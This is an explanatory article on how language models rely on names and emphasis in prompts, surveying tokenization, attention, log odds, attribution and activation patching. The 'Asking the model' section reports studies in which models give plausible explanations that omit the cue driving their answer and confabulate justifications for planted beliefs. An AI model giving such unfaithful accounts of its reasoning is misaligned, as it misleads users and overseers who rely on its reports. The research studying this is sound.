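# How language models use the names, context and emphasis in a prompt

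## How a language model reads a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the end and runs again until the answer is complete. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Their developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then train it to answer questions and follow instructions.

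Most prompts name somebody or something. Take this one:

> Anna Keller works for Porsche. Her employer has its head office in the city of

A good model continues with "Stuttgart", using two facts from different sources. Anna Keller is fictional, so only the prompt connects her with Porsche. The prompt doesn't mention Stuttgart, so the model must connect Porsche with the city from its stored knowledge, which it learned in training. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *Glossary* makes the same distinction, describing the text in front of a model as a "working memory" separate from the training data.

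Some prompts require almost only recall, while others require almost only keeping track of the text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) includes an example of each, and in both the right answer depends on a name. A model can complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" only if it has learned where the Colosseum is, so swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre tests recall. It can complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary" without any information about a particular John or Mary, so swapping Mary for Alice tests whether the model keeps track of the sentence.

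The Porsche prompt, like any similar prompt, raises two questions. The first is whether the answer depends on the names. Replacing Porsche with BMW should change the answer to Munich, while replacing Anna Keller with Grace Okafor should change nothing, and a model could get either case wrong. The second is whether emphasis changes what the answer depends on. A user might write PORSCHE in capitals, repeat the first sentence, or ask the model to pay close attention to the employer. The facts stay the same, so the answer should too, but the model might now rely more on some words and less on others.

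Both questions are about reliance, which is how much the model's answer changes when somebody changes one cue and keeps everything else the same. A cue is any part of the prompt that could influence the answer. The way a model processes text already rules out some possibilities.

### Tokens

Before the model runs, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole but often splits rarer ones. For example, one tokenizer splits "Ostriches" into "O", "str", "ich" and "es" (*Broken Words, Broken Performance*, 2025). A surname can be split in the same way, and the model then has to rebuild the name from its pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies this rebuilding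 by splitting ordinary words, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble", and comparing the result with what the model computes for the whole word.

How the tokenizer splits a name can affect how well a model handles it, but the evidence is mixed. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* reports generally better results across several language tasks when the tokenizer splits no words. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for Arab place names. The models it tested did worst on names that formed a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary Arabic word with other meanings. Ambiguity may explain both results. A fragment like "str" could belong to hundreds of words, and a whole token is also ambiguous if it is both a town's name and a common noun.

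Capital letters and spaces also affect how text is split into tokens. According to OpenAI's page, a tokenizer can encode "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it differently. This complicates experiments on emphasis. The model may receive different tokens for "PORSCHE" than for "Porsche", so if the answer changes, the cause could be the unfamiliar spelling rather than the emphasis.

The model also receives tokens that the user never typed. Chat software adds markers that show who is speaking and where each message starts. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and this working is added to the text. The prompt can then influence the answer directly or through that working.

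### Layers and the running vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. It also needs information about each token's position, since "John thanked Mary" and "Mary thanked John" contain the same words. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3).

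Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads, which run side by side, move information from one token to another. Its feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Both parts read a token's current vector, compute something from it and add the result back:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

Each token has a vector that, at any depth in the model, is the sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, in which what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it. Researchers still use this description. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), for example, gives the same sum in its background.

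In the Porsche prompt, the model predicts the next token from the running vector at the final "of". That word has no connection with Stuttgart, so any information pointing to Stuttgart must come from earlier in the prompt, and only the attention heads can bring it to that vector. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that the feed-forward block handles each position independently, while the heads read the current position and all earlier ones.

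A head that is updating one token can take information only from that token and earlier ones. The model therefore computes its vectors for "Anna Keller" without any input from "Porsche", which comes later, but its vectors for "Her" can draw on both. If a user adds "the employer's name is important" at the end of the prompt, the remark can't change the vectors at "Porsche". It can only lead the tokens after it to take more from those vectors. The same remark at the start of the prompt can affect everything after it.

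*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this design is documented for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's Gemini models, and that Anthropic's research implies Claude uses it too. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Most experiments on the internal workings of models use smaller ones whose parameters anyone can download.

### The attention formula

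Vaswani and colleagues wrote the work of an attention head as one formula:

**softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V**

The head first uses its own matrices, learned in training, to compute three shorter vectors from each token's running vector: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, stacked in rows. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token it may use. It does this by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. QKᵀ is the table of these dot products.

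The head next divides each product by √d, where d is the length of a query or key. Long vectors tend to give large products, and the division keeps them in a moderate range. The model replaces the scores for later tokens with minus infinity, which gives those tokens a weight of zero. Softmax converts the remaining scores into attention weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. A last matrix converts this sum to the length of the running vector, and the layer adds the converted sum to that vector.

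Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, d is 64, and the dot products are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √64, which is 8, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the rest of the calculation, using made-up value vectors of only two numbers each.

| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.01, 0) | (0.007, 0) |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 0) | (0.48, 0) |
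| Third | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.27) |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (0.49, 0.27) |

Without the division by 8, the first token would have taken 99.97% of the weight.

The first token gets two-thirds of the attention but adds almost nothing, because its value vector is close to zero. The third token gets a weight of only 0.09 but supplies all of the second number. A picture of this head's attention weights would wrongly make the first token look the most important.

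The weights must add up to 1, so a token with an empty value adds nothing to the output but still takes weight away from the other tokens. Without the first token, the other two weights would rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output would be (1.46, 0.81), three times as large.

### Why attention is not reliance

Real models behave like the toy example. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues examined BERT, an early Google model with 144 heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the size of the vector it applies to, and most of these tokens' apparent importance disappeared. For the separator, larger weights tended to go with smaller vectors (rank correlation −0.69).

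Newer models do something similar with the first token of the text. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured each token's contribution to a layer's output from its attention weight, the size of its value vector and whether that vector points the same way as the output. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but made only 0.142 of the contribution. The paper gives identical figures for a smaller Llama, possibly through a copying error, but the smallest Llama tested shows a similar gap, 0.632 against 0.243. Across all tokens, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in contribution. Excluding the first token raised this to 45%, and also including the direction of the value vectors raised it to 83%. Attention weights are therefore a partial guide to how much ordinary words contribute, but not a substitute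 for measuring it.

The first token affects what the model predicts. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its value vector towards zero, the model's predictions of ordinary text grew steadily worse. They argue that this vector, which is small but points against those of the other tokens, cancels the noise from many tiny weights elsewhere.

Even a perfect measure of how much a token contributes to one layer would not show how much the answer relies on that token, because a later layer may ignore or cancel the contribution. A token's vector can also hold information from other tokens. By the middle of the model, the vector at "Her" may already hold something about Porsche, so a head that gives a large weight to "Her" could be picking up the employer's name from there. The direct way to find out how much the answer relies on a cue is to change the cue and run the model again. The difference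 between attention and reliance also matters for emphasis. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, raise the attention scores of chosen tokens while the model runs, but giving more weight to a vector that holds almost nothing still adds very little.

### Probabilities and log odds

After the last layer, the model multiplies the running vector at the final token by one more matrix. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

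Probabilities are a natural way to report an answer, but log odds are better for measuring a change in one. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose one name swap lowers the probability of "Stuttgart" from 0.80 to 0.60, and another lowers it from 0.99 to 0.97. The first drop is ten times as large in probability, but the two are about the same size inside the model and in log odds. In the first, the odds fall from 4 (0.80/0.20) to 1.5, so the log odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41, a drop of 0.98. In the second, the log odds fall from 4.60 to 3.48, a drop of 1.12.

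Log odds suit these models because softmax makes an answer's odds equal to e to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the other tokens. Raising the answer's logit while leaving the others unchanged therefore raises its log odds by exactly the same amount. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) proves this and gives an extreme example in which moving an answer from 99% to 99.9999% changes its probability by less than one percentage point but requires an increase of 9.22 in its logit. When the answer is compared with only one other token, such as Munich, the log odds are the answer's logit minus the other token's logit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses this difference to compare the two names in sentences like the one about John and Mary.

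Logits also let researchers split a prediction into the direct contributions of the model's parts, which probabilities do not allow. The final running vector is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head and feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this method in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

Log odds also show changes that a user who sees only the model's top answer would miss. If replacing Anna Keller with Grace Okafor lowered the probability of "Stuttgart" from 0.80 to 0.60, "Stuttgart" would still be the most likely answer.

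## How researchers measure which words matter

Researchers can directly test how much a model relies on a cue by changing it, but the result depends on the kind of change, and each change requires another run. They have therefore also developed methods that estimate each word's effect with less computation. They usually judge these estimates by how well they match the direct tests.

### Deleting or masking a word

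The simplest change is to take the word out. The table shows this change to the Porsche prompt ("Anna Keller works for Porsche. Her employer has its head office in the city of") and two name swaps. The probabilities are invented, and the log odds compare Stuttgart with Munich.

| Change to the prompt | Stuttgart | Munich | Log odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.00 | |
| Delete "Porsche" | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.69 | −3.69 |
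| Delete "Anna Keller" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 | −0.92 |
| Replace Porsche with BMW | 0.04 | 0.80 | −3.00 | −5.99 |
| Replace Anna Keller with Grace Okafor | 0.78 | 0.04 | 2.97 | −0.03 |

Deleting "Porsche" changes the odds from 20 to 1 for Stuttgart to 2 to 1 for Munich, so the answer clearly relies on the employer. Deleting "Anna Keller" also lowers the log odds of Stuttgart, by 0.92, even though no fact about her bears on the answer. This may be because the model is worse at continuing broken text, since what remains begins "works for Porsche. Her employer", which has no subject and nobody for "Her" to refer to.

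*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states this worry as a condition: masking a word is a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. Choosing the alternative carefully removes some of the problem. Deleting "Anna Keller" lowers the log odds by 1.79 when the alternative is all other tokens (from 0.80/0.20 to 0.40/0.60). This is about twice the drop measured against Munich alone, because the broken sentence moves probability to continuations that have nothing to do with either city.

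Masking puts a placeholder in the gap. Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, replaced each word of a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chat model) with an underscore, one word at a time. They generated three answers with the full prompt and three with each masked version, and scored every answer on something measurable, such as its length. The importance of a word is then

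**average of |score with the full prompt − score with the word masked|**

This method works on commercial models because it needs only their answers. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, instructions with a large overall effect tended to contain at least one high-scoring word. But even a word with no effect gets a positive score, because the models chose their words partly at random. Two answers to the same prompt would differ in length anyway, and taking absolute values makes that random variation look like importance.

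Removing one word at a time also misses the combined effect of several words. Adding the instruction "Respond in the form of a long story" usually changed the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers more than masking any single word in it did. Repetition can also hide a word's effect, which matters for measuring emphasis because people often stress a fact by repeating it. If a prompt names the employer, Porsche, twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, and the model would wrongly appear to ignore the employer.

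*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a remedy that earlier researchers developed. They delete many random subsets of the prompt and fit a linear model that gives each part a score. The scores of the parts that remain add up to a prediction of the answer's probability. If the prompt mentions Porsche twice, each mention is deleted half the time, and the answer changes only when both are gone, then each mention gets half of the effect.

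### Swapping a word for a comparable one

Replacing a word instead of deleting it keeps the sentence intact. Replacing Anna Keller with Grace Okafor changes the log odds by only 0.03, which correctly shows that the person hardly matters. Replacing Porsche with BMW changes them more than deleting Porsche did, because it both removes support for Stuttgart and adds support for Munich.

A swap measures the difference between two words, so a poor choice of replacement can hide a cue. For example, replacing Porsche with Mercedes-Benz, which also has its head office in Stuttgart, would leave the answer unchanged even though the model relies on the employer as much as before. It is safer to use several replacements and to decide in advance which should change the answer.

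The replacement should also match the original in everything except the property under study. "Grace Okafor" suggests a different national origin from "Anna Keller", may split into a different number of tokens, and may contain names that were rarer in the training data. If the answer had changed, any of these differences could have been the reason. Researchers use such swaps to test whether models reason worse about unfamiliar names and whether a name shifts their judgements.

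### Gradients and other attribution scores

Attribution scores (also called saliency scores) estimate how much each token contributed to an answer. Many use the gradient, the rate at which the answer's logit changes when one number in a token's vector changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all tokens.

A common score, input times gradient, multiplies each number in a token's vector by its gradient and adds up the products. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes it as a first-order approximation, which assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate however large the change to the input. That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the prompt's information about the employer has strength x, between 0 and 1, and contributes 1 − (1 − x)² to the logit for "Stuttgart". The slope, 2(1 − x), is zero at full strength, so input times gradient gives the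 employer no importance, even though removing the information would reduce the contribution from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope along the whole path from an empty input to the real one. In this example the average is 1, which is the true effect. The method needs more passes through the model, and researchers have to decide what counts as an empty input.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied attribution to mistakes small models made on ordinary benchmarks. For each mistake, they took the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a right one, and traced it back to the prompt with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among each layer's inputs, working back from the last layer to the first. They kept only cases where the wrong token's logit was higher by more than 1, an odds ratio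 of about 2.7, and where substituting the right token corrected the answer. Only 17% of the failures on long agent tasks and 41% of those in mathematics met both conditions. Among the cases they kept, the scores were informative for only some.

Attribution methods are also hard to compare. One kind of check keeps each token with a probability that depends on its score, then measures how well the original answer is preserved. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method giving high scores to everything keeps more of the prompt and can do better for that reason alone.

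### Why attention weights mislead

A model computes attention weights every time it runs, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Researchers typically average the weights over all heads and layers and present the result as a map of what the model used. In many models, the first token would dominate such a map.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks. They wanted models to handle endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, but Llama 2 13B predicted text very badly once the first tokens dropped out. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens as well as the recent ones reduced this to 5.40. The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of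 5.60.

Xiao and colleagues trace the effect to softmax, which makes a head put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. The first tokens are convenient because almost every later token can attend to them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found a clear case in Google's Gemma 7B. One head in the first layer responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it puts its weight on the marker that starts the text, whose value vector is very small, so the head has almost no effect. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, the start marker received almost 80% of all attention.

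Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop tokens from blending into each other. When they removed Gemma's start marker, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the other tokens' vectors much more. Sinks may do more than absorb spare weight. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis by researchers who argue that sinks hold global information that shapes the output.

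Analysts can correct for an attention sink by leaving it out or by looking only at changes in weight. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) use the second method in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*. In one model for images and text, a placeholder at the start received about 0.3 of the attention at every step, so they subtracted each part's average weight and studied how its weight rose and fell around that average.

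Mixing between tokens is harder to correct for. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the effect with the attention that the word received. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in layers two to four, and 0.29 in the last layer. By then each position held information from many words.

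Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back through the layers. If the final token's weight on "Her" is 0.6, and the weight of "Her" on "Porsche" one layer earlier is 0.5, that path counts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Rollout adds up all such paths, after adjusting for the part of each vector that carries over unchanged. This raised the last-layer correlation to 0.71. The improvement did not extend to a larger model that judged the tone of film reviews, where all the attention measures had correlations of only about 0.1 with gradient scores.

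Mixing also complicates experiments that block attention. Gupta and colleagues note that even when the current token is prevented from attending to an image, it may still get the image's content from tokens in between. They therefore block attention to the image from every token that follows it.

### The argument over attention as explanation

The dispute began with an older design, the recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. In the late 2010s, many language systems were recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, and papers often presented that layer's weights as the reason for a prediction.

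Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and found weak agreement. On film reviews, the average rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30. They also looked for different weights that would give the same prediction, and usually found them. In one negative review, the model gave a large weight to "waste". When Jain and Wallace moved that weight to "was", the model still judged the review equally negative. Serrano and Smith (2019) reported that attention weights often failed to pick out the parts of the text that mattered most to the prediction.

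Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a model learns its attention together with everything else, so weights imposed from outside don't belong to any model that training produced. They added that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. On one news dataset, a model with equal weights for all words scored 0.960, against 0.964 with normal attention. Attention made little difference there, so changing the weights could prove little.

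Another of their tests gave the learned weights to a simpler model that looked at each word alone. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped. In predicting diabetes from hospital records, the simpler model scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with alternative weights from a network trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. But those alternative weights worked as well as the originals on anaemia records.

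A year later, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reviewed the debate and asked in its subtitle why researchers should use attention as an explanation when they have saliency methods. Transformers have made the question harder because they have hundreds or thousands of heads that do different things. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a small Microsoft model a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gave large weights to the three distances in the report, while two others mostly weighted unrelated text.

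The AT2 method learns from deletion tests how far to trust each attention head, then combines the heads' weights accordingly. It predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new answer, while using a fraction of the computation. Attention can therefore be a good guide to what a model relies on, but only after researchers calibrate it against direct tests.

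Other recent results show that the raw amount of attention can mean little. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya increased the attention that small models gave to punctuation and words such as "of" and "the" by 16–24%, but predictions did not improve overall. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models had to avoid a particular word. In the hardest cases, the instruction's mention of that word received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded.

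A small attention weight can also have a large effect. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), the last few positions before the answer made up only 6–8% of the attention to the word naming the user's topic. In the smaller of two models, that share accounted for most of the word's effect.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented at a 2025 conference, measured what happens when attention changes instead of reading the weights as they stand. Their Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) adds a number αⱼ to the attention score of each token j, before softmax and in every head and layer. It then searches for the values that minimise

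**−log p(answer) + λ Σ σ(αⱼ)**

The first term rewards biases that make the answer more likely. The second penalizes each large bias, where σ maps each αⱼ into the range from 0 to 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tokens that keep a large bias count as important.

To test ABO, Zhang and colleagues hid a sentence with a password in irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. A good method should give almost all of its score to the instructions, the password sentence and the question. In the test of Llama 2 7B with 1,000 tokens of context, those parts would get 7.5% if every token scored equally. Input times gradient gave them 12%, AT2 21% and ABO 42%. In the test of Mistral 7B with 10,000 tokens, AT2 gave them 6% and ABO 15%. Even ABO, the best method in the comparison, gave most of its score to the irrelevant text.

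The test may be slightly unfair, since irrelevant text can still affect a model a little. ABO also finds the tokens that would support the answer if they received more attention, which is different from measuring how much the model relied on them in the original run. It may have used them very little.

### Meaningful and random nouns

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, swapped words in prompts and examined the models' attention. They asked two models of about 7 billion parameters to translate sentences and put four example translations in each prompt. Some prompts also described how the researchers had chosen the examples, using headings that labeled them as having similar words or similar syntax. In other prompts, the researchers replaced "words" and "syntax" with random nouns, which produced headings such as "examples with similar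 nobody".

The headings improved translation in most settings, and the random ones helped about as much as the accurate ones. Swapping the two descriptions, so that each was wrong, sometimes helped more than the correct order. Tang and colleagues then averaged the attention to the nouns over all heads. In most comparisons, the meaningful nouns received no more attention than the random ones, except in the early layers. They concluded that the choice of nouns mostly makes no difference to the models.

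The translation results support this for headings of this kind. They are much weaker evidence about nouns in general, because translating a sentence doesn't require information about how somebody chose the examples, whereas responding to the Porsche prompt does require information about the employer. The attention results add little, because an average over all heads can hide a few that treat the two kinds of noun very differently, and a random noun might attract attention by being out of place.

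### Activation patching

Deletion and swapping can establish that a word matters but not where in the model it has its effect. Activation patching can locate the effect. It starts with two prompts that differ in one cue, such as the Porsche prompt and its BMW version, and then takes three runs:

1. Run the Porsche prompt and save the model's internal values.
2. Run the BMW prompt and record the log odds.
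3. Run the BMW prompt again, but replace one internal value, such as the running vector at "BMW" after layer 5, with the saved value from the same place in the Porsche run.

The result is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

**recovery = (patched − BMW) / (Porsche − BMW)**

In the invented example, the Porsche and BMW prompts have log odds of 3.00 and −3.00. If the patch raises the BMW prompt's log odds to 2.40, it recovers 5.40 of the 6.00 difference, or 90%, so the vector at that depth carries most of the information about the employer. Patching "Keller" would recover nothing, because that name comes before the employer's.

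Copying in the other direction, from the BMW run into the Porsche run, tests whether the answer depends on the original value. The two directions can give different results. If two heads each supply the employer's name, either may be enough to restore the answer, while losing one doesn't change it.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*) patched in both directions and also ablated heads, which means removing their output. They gave a small open model, Pythia-410M, prompts with varying counts of two symbols and looked for the heads through which the counts shifted its preference between two answers. Ablating sets of 1 to 12 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect. They also tested eight heads chosen with such artificial prompts on a task in ordinary language, judging which of two states had more reports supporting it. Ablating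 these heads lowered the model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

Patching depends on a good pair of prompts. Tan and colleagues note that such pairs are hard to construct for failures in real use. The names in the two prompts must also have the same number of tokens, or later positions won't match. Testing every head and position takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the results with less compute. *Matryoshka attribution* identifies this method with input times gradient, and both are less accurate when the change is large.

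### Asking the model

A user can also ask the model which words influenced its answer, or read the steps a reasoning model writes out. Researchers test these reports by adding a cue to the prompt, confirming that it changes the answer, and checking whether the model mentions it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. In one test, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and this and similar cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models gave plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the cue.

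Reasoning models are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but still not reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

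*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* tested two reasoning models by planting a false topic directly in their internal values while the prompt still named the true one. The models made up justifications for the planted topic. The researchers also blocked all attention to the true topic. In normal runs, this made both models lose the topic every time. After the planting, the block had no effect and the planted topic stayed in place every time, so the answer no longer relied on the true topic, even though it was still in the prompt.

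Models can also contain information that does not appear in their answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied spoken stress, the prominence given to some words when reading aloud. They used audiobook recordings in which software had rated each word's stress on three levels. Qwen3.8 27B, an open Chinese model, was given only the text and 500 labelled examples. It rated 62.0% of words correctly, the same as giving every word its most common rating. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, reached 66.7%. The same probe reached only 62.9% on the vectors from before the first layer, so most of its advantage came from information that the model had computed from context.

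The words a reader stresses aren't necessarily the ones a model relies on. Someone reading the Porsche prompt aloud might stress "Anna", which has no bearing on the answer, and pass quickly over "Porsche", which determines it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also caution that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information when it generates text. The ratings vary by reader, and two readers of the same text agreed on only 63.8% of words.

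## What happens to a name inside the model

To complete the Porsche prompt, a model has to connect "Porsche" with "Stuttgart", a word the prompt doesn't contain. Researchers have traced this kind of recall with activation patching, usually on shorter prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the next word should be "German".

### From a name to a fact

The usual account of recall goes back to two papers: *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). With additions by later researchers, it has three steps:

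1. Early attention heads gather the pieces of the name at its last token. The vector at "Merkel" takes in "Angela", so it now stands for one particular person.
2. Early and middle layers, mainly their feed-forward blocks, add facts about that person to the same vector. Some of these facts have nothing to do with the question.
3. The final position picks up from "mother tongue" what kind of fact to look for, and later attention heads copy the matching fact there from the name.

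In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found much the same path in two of Google's Gemma 2 models for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

More recent work complicates the middle step. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 prompts on each of two models. They froze the name's vector at its value after a given layer, used that value in every later layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, so the model finishes processing the name early.

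They then looked for the layers that this work requires. They sent Merkel's vector through only a few chosen layers. For the layers in between, they used values from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need those in-between layers. Recall needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and the necessary layers were often not next to each other. For more than 80% of the facts, they also found a different, deeper set of layers that produced the same answer, although the model may never use this backup in a normal run.

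Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to think of a fact as stored in one layer. Their results also make it harder to separate adding facts to the name from copying them out. When they gave the later layers the finished vector but replaced everything before it with the Gates values, recall failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. In those cases, information must have moved from the name to other tokens before the name's vector was complete.

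Where recall happens also varies with the model and the name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the strongest effects are in early attention layers. When a name is a single token, part of the effect moves to the word after it. The paper suggests that a short name gives the model too few positions to build up the facts.

At the final position, some heads make anything connected with the entity more likely, other parts of the model make anything of the right kind more likely, and these contributions add up. In the Porsche prompt, "Stuttgart" would gain from both because it is linked to Porsche and is a city. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of possible answers to a question predicts how concentrated the signal for that kind of question is in individual heads.

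Some facts depend on the date, such as who leads a government. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identified two routes by which four open models use a date in the prompt. In the first, the date changes the vector at the name, so that later attention heads read out the fact for that year. In the second, the final position takes the date directly from the prompt and favours the answer that fits it. The models used both routes on most prompts, and the effects added up. The first route is possible only if the date comes before the name.

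If the model attaches general information to a name, the internal effect of a name swap should carry over from one question to another. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how far it does in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. In one example, they replace the software name SLIB with another, JDeveloper, in questions about the programming language. They record how this changes the model's vectors halfway through the layers, then add that change to the vectors for a question about who developed SLIB. They compare the resulting shift in log odds between "Oracle Corporation" and "Java" with the shift from actually swapping the names.

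In small Qwen and Llama models, the transplanted change removed 45% and 49% of the error that comes from predicting no shift. In a small Gemma model it removed only 22%, but this rose to 58–68% in later tests that restored the marker at the start of the text. The shift that carried over was mainly common to both questions, such as a general move towards "Oracle Corporation". The part specific to each question did not carry over reliably in these small models. A name's vector therefore holds something the model can reuse across questions, but the question also affects what the model gets from it.

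### Representing and copying a name

Much of this research treats the vector at a name's last token as representing the whole entity. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested this in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* by having models generate the full name from that vector alone. The best models exactly reproduced up to 65% of the names in a collection of news text. When Microsoft's Phi-2 also had access to the original sentence, its score rose from 64% to 93%. The last token's vector often doesn't hold the full spelling, and the model gets the rest from the earlier text.

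Names seem to get special treatment. When Morand and colleagues used random three-token stretches of text instead of names, Phi-2 rebuilt only 9% of them from the vector alone and 19% when the sentence was also available. Frequent names were easier to rebuild than rare ones, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. Since rare names also tend to split into more tokens, some of the harm that people attribute to splitting may come from rarity.

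A model can apparently recall a fact without first forming a vector from which the name can be read out. Hochman and colleagues looked for such a vector along the recall paths they studied and found one in only 13% of cases in Llama and 9% in Qwen. These low figures may partly reflect a weaker method, because they used a fixed prompt to read out the names, whereas Morand and colleagues trained a prompt for this purpose.

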